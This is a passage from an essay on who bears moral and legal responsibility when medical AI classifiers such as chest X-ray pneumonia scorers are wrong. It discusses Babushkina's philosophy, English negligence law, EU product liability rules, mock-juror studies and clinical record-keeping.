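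The distinction between errors and mistakes works better if a mistake is a departure from the path a competent person would take. A radiologist who doesn't bother to open last year's film departs from that path and is responsible for the result, whereas a network can't skip a step. On this reading, a radiologist who does everything properly and is still wrong has made an error but not a mistake. Babushkina would probably accept this, because she is mainly concerned with mistakes that a properly trained doctor could reasonably have avoided.

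A radiologist doesn't choose what she sees. Training has fixed how a white patch looks to her, and she can't decide to see clear lungs any more than the network can decide to return 0.10. If liberty means freedom from physical causes, and such causes determine everything people do, then nobody meets the liberty condition and nobody has ever made a mistake. A weaker notion of liberty avoids this conclusion by counting the radiologist as free because she can look again, ask about the patient's history, and change her mind when a colleague points out that the "pneumonia" is a fold of skin. The hypnotised man can't reconsider his belief about the wallet in this way, and the classifier can't reconsider its score. But a future program might order a second X-ray when the first was blurred and revise its conclusion. The liberty condition therefore gives a much stronger reason to exclude the man's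 classifier than to exclude every possible diagnostic program.

### Two diagnosticians

Babushkina then grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI system is more than a tool. To see what would follow, she imagines a traveller between possible worlds who falls ill with fatigue, chest pain and difficulty breathing.

In one world the traveller sees Π, a human being whose brain has been altered to work exactly as a neural network does. Π receives an image of his lungs, but she doesn't know that it is an X-ray or that it shows lungs. One colleague has sorted other images under labels and hasn't told her how. Another has used those images to build a filter that Π can neither inspect nor adjust. She applies the filter and reports that the traveller's image is 10% similar to the pattern for condition x, 40% to the pattern for y and 50% to the pattern for w.

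In the other world, he sees Ω, who follows the best medical textbooks. Ω takes his history, examines him, forms a hypothesis and orders tests. She then checks the results against his symptoms until she can explain what is causing them and what might help.

Suppose the traveller has condition y, so Π's best match was wrong. Babushkina thinks Π still hasn't made a diagnostic mistake. Π can't fail to find a similarity, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. If the match misleads, the fault lies in the labels or the filter, which other people made. Π also didn't fail to answer the traveller's question, "What is wrong with me?", because she never tried to. If Π had built the filter herself, Babushkina would consider holding her responsible for its failures, apart from those caused by wrong labels or unrepresentative images.

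On this account, Π's report is true, because his image did match w's pattern best, whatever was wrong with him. But Babushkina's figures fit that reading badly because they add up to 100, and similarities don't have to. A photograph of one twin can be 95% similar to photographs of both. If the figures are softmax scores, they are better read as label frequencies, so Π's report means something closer to "half of the images like this one carried the label w". People can check that, and if only 30 in 100 such images carried the label, the report was wrong about the images too.

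Neither version contains the claim that the traveller has w, so if he believes it, someone else must have told him. A clinic that gives him Π's figures on a sheet headed "Your diagnosis" has made a claim about his lungs that Π could not make, because Π has no information about them. This supports Babushkina's conclusion about Π and means that the complaint should go to whoever chose the heading.

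The comparison is slightly unfair, because Ω is an ideal doctor while Π has all the limits of existing programs. A better match for Π is a radiologist who reads X-rays overnight for a hospital abroad, with no notes and no way to question the patients. If she misses an obvious collapsed lung, she has made a mistake, even though she did only part of what Babushkina means by diagnosis. So Π is excused by being unable to examine the labels, adjust the filter or find out what the image shows, not by having a narrow task. The contrast with Ω is more useful as a warning to hospitals that if they let pattern matching replace the whole process, they would lose the patient's account of his illness and much of the chance to catch a wrong diagnosis.

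### The blame vacuum

When people blame a classifier, they create what Babushkina calls a blame vacuum. They treat the program as the offender, although it cannot sensibly be blamed, and overlook the people who could have prevented the harm. She also rejects the excuse that a misdiagnosis of this kind was an accident. An accident is something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but anyone who uses a classifier can learn that its scores depend on its training images and labels.

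She therefore wants clinicians to have a duty to understand what kind of output they are using and where it stops being reliable. She suggests treating it as a form of negligence if they rely mainly on a score and misread it. Makers who never explained how to read the score have failed in a duty of their own.

In a later paper, Babushkina turns from whom to blame afterwards to how someone should decide beforehand. In her example, a person must decide whether to take home a pet she can't see. She knows only that a program with a high success rate has classified the animal as probably a dog. She doesn't know that the program tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs. Babushkina denies that relying on AI is like acting with a gun to one's head, because the user is still free and can look for more information. The person must ask what reason the output gives her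 to believe anything about the animal.

Knowing what a score depends on is a demanding duty for an emergency doctor at three in the morning. She can't tell from the screen that a pneumothorax score depends partly on chest drains. She can reasonably be expected to know only what someone has made available to her, so the maker and the hospital have the heavier duty of finding out what the score depends on and telling her.

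The man's doctor may not need to know how the network works inside. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, point out that people can test a program's reliability by comparing enough of its outputs with known results. They still think doctors gain from seeing why a program reached its recommendation. In their example, a program recommends a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity, and when the doctor looks into it, she learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. The man's doctor most urgently needs to know which patients the program was tested on, how often a score of 0.85 has been right in her hospital, and what the program tends to miss.

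### Responsibility without a speaker

The example of a faulty blood test suggests that responsibility for a wrong number doesn't depend on who, if anyone, asserted that the man had pneumonia. Suppose a hospital's analyser reports a dangerously high potassium level in a woman whose level is normal, and the treatment to lower it harms her. The analyser has asserted nothing. If the laboratory skipped its routine checks, the laboratory is responsible for the harm. If the sensor was faulty when it left the factory, the maker is responsible. If the printout included a warning that the sample was damaged and the doctor didn't read it, the doctor is responsible. Two or three of them may share the responsibility, each for failing to do something they should have done.

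Responsibility for the 0.85 divides the same way. The maker should have tested the program on suitable patients, the hospital should have checked it on its own patients, and the doctor should have noticed that the man was losing weight and had smoked for 40 years.

Whether someone made an assertion still matters for the duty to retract. A doctor who wrongly told the man that he had pneumonia owes him a correction, even if the doctor was careful and is not to blame. An engineer who told him nothing may be responsible for the harm but has no statement to retract.

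### Following or rejecting a score in English law

Negligence law also distinguishes being wrong from being at fault. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how this distinction applies to doctors in England who use AI. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must be logically defensible.

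Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow a program's recommendation, even if the program is more accurate than the average doctor, because it may not be more accurate than a particular doctor with a particular patient. Berz proposes that a doctor should have to justify rejecting an output only if the device is lawful, suitable for the patient, and endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the device produced the output. If these conditions hold, general unease about AI would not justify rejecting the output, but evidence that the device performs badly on similar patients might.

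Suppose the doctor rejects the man's score of 0.85 and sends him home untreated, and he nearly dies of pneumonia. She may explain that at her hospital's prevalence of 5%, the score corresponds to only a 23% chance of pneumonia. That would show that she understood the score, but not that she acted reasonably, since a 23% chance of a serious infection is a good reason to do something. Berz notes that courts have found it indefensible not to refer a patient for an available test when the risk was small but the possible harm was serious. A doctor who reads the score correctly and does nothing may be in a worse position than one who had a reason to think it meaningless.

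Suppose she follows the score and misses the tumour. On Berz's account, relying on an endorsed program is normally reasonable, but less so if she uses it on a kind of patient it wasn't designed for or if the heat map contradicts the result. If the map showed a bright patch over a metal marker, she should have checked the film again. The family would also have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that her failure caused the harm. They may be unable to do so if the tumour was already incurable on the day of the X-ray, even if she was careless.

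### When the program is a defective product

Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier ones. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left a program launched on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the wording. A classifier that a hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

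The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, but not information. The content of an e-book therefore falls outside the law, and that presumably includes a wrong drug dose in a medical textbook. "Pneumonia 0.85" is information in the ordinary sense. But the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the law, list AI systems among the software it covers, because software can cause damage when it runs, and treat their developers as manufacturers. A court would therefore most likely ask whether the program was defective, and could leave open whether its output was an assertion.

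A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong score is poor evidence of a defect, because even with perfect calibration, 15 of every 100 patients who score 0.85 don't have pneumonia. A program that misses untreated pneumothoraces because it learned to look for chest drains is much more likely to count as defective. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must take into account its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a flag meant to move urgent scans to the front of the queue serves much the same purpose.

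Under the recitals, a warning not to rely on the scores alone also can't make a defective program safe, particularly if the maker could foresee that busy doctors would rely on them anyway. The warning still matters when a court considers what safety people could expect, because it describes how doctors should use the program.

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them. This would be very hard if it meant explaining the inside of a neural network, so the directive provides some help. Courts must presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it must disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of injury. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and that technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The recitals mention machine learning as one source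 of such complexity.

Makers can rebut these presumptions. Unless national law excludes this defence, they can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. A maker would struggle to prove that for a classifier that relied on chest drains as a shortcut, because researchers had described this problem by 2019.

A doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if a defect in the classifier also caused the harm. A hospital can also legally become a manufacturer, for instance by building a classifier for its own use or by substantially retraining one without the original manufacturer's involvement. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% preferred to share it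 with the manufacturer.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out what makers and hospitals must do before anything goes wrong. For high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need outside assessment, it requires technical documentation, human oversight and the keeping of automatic logs. An amendment delaying these duties came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

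The delay also affects claims for compensation. Under the product liability rules, courts presume a defect when a product can't log its own operation as the law requires. Until August 2028, a patient probably can't rely on the AI Act's logging rules for that presumption, though other safety laws for medical devices still apply. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive it.

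### What mock jurors make of a flag

In the United States, juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects their verdicts in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Some versions left out AI. In others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it as the radiologist did, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong.

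The team then ran a follow-up with 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026. In its scenario, an AI system correctly flags a patient's brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffers permanent brain damage. In one version the radiologist reads the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other she reads it both before and after.

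| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025: AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025: AI missed it too, with its error rate | About 33% |
| 2025: AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

When the radiologist overruled a correct flag, her result was nearly 20 percentage points worse than with no AI. When she read the scan twice, the result was about the same as with no AI, according to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care.

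Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is never wrong, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn its error rate. This makes sense for a radiologist who dismissed a flag. If jurors had heard how few of the women with an elevated result in Ambinder's mammogram study had cancer, they would probably be slower to condemn someone for doubting one such result. Bernstein's explanation fits the 33% figure less well, because in that case the radiologist and the program agreed. Those participants learned the false omission rate, which is the share of the program's all-clears that are wrong. If that rate was low, they may have concluded that the radiologist had good reason to feel reassured.

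The jump from 56% to nearly 75% is consistent with jurors treating the flag as a warning that someone gave the radiologist and she ignored, but there are other possible explanations. Participants might be just as hard on a doctor who disregarded an abnormal blood test, which isn't a warning from anybody. They also knew that the flag was right, and hindsight makes any ignored sign look important. In the follow-up, a second reading helped the radiologist a lot, even though she received and rejected the same flag in both versions. Participants therefore seem to have cared about how carefully she reached her own view, not only about whether she ignored a warning. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the flag with a colleague's remark in one version and a laboratory result in another, and keep everything else the same.

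The penalty may also depend on what the program recommends. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors a case about chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave a doctor who accepted it 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74. The German doctors, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings in all three groups. A doctor who rejected the standard dose also went against ordinary practice, so the lower ratings can't show how much the AI's advice contributed by itself.

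These verdicts were based on short written stories, without lawyers, witnesses or discussion among jurors. They could still change how radiologists behave. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. But in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists at a British hospital were wary at first of overruling a chest X-ray program, then soon became comfortable doing so because they knew the patients' histories, which the program lacked.

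### What to record and what to tell the patient

The 2026 experiment gives doctors a practical reason to write down their own reading before they look at the score. It also protects the patient, because the two readings are then independent. For the man with the cough, a useful entry might be:

*Own reading, before AI: hazy area, right lower lung, probably infection. AI program, version 3.1: pneumonia 0.85. Program does not assess for tumours. Treated for pneumonia. Repeat X-ray in six weeks.*

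The version number matters because a retrained network may score the same image differently. The line about tumours matters because a high score for pneumonia is no evidence that the program checked for anything else. A later reader might mistake the shorter "AI: pneumonia" for a diagnosis that someone had made.

Missing records can hurt a hospital in court. Berz describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably. In another case, *Shawe-Lincoln*, a missing telephone log didn't have that effect because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that courts could treat missing AI outputs like the missing noise measurements if the hospital had a duty to keep them. A hospital should then also record how the doctor weighed the score, since the score alone can't show whether she used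 it sensibly.

The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short for a missed tumour. Under the product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue after discovering the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Some hospitals already store the program's findings permanently with the images, which seems safer, provided they also keep the doctor's reasons.

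Berz thinks patients should know when a program plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis, though they don't need to understand how it works. Under *Montgomery* (2015), English law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. If a program is known to miss disease more often in certain kinds of patients, those patients may have a right to be told. Berz is less sure this applies when nobody has tested the program on such patients, because the duty concerns known and significant risks. That gives makers an incentive not to look for weaknesses that doctors might then have to disclose.

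If the doctor read "0.85" aloud to the man, it would tell him very little, and he would probably hear it as his chance of having pneumonia. If 20% of patients with his symptoms have pneumonia, she could say: "A computer program that used only your X-ray marked it as likely pneumonia. About six in ten patients like you with that result turn out to have it. I've examined you and I also think it's an infection, but the program doesn't check for everything, so I want another X-ray in six weeks." He then knows where the number came from, which part of the opinion is hers, and why he has to come back. If the maker later announces that version 3.1 scored some X-rays too high, the hospital can find his name and tell him.
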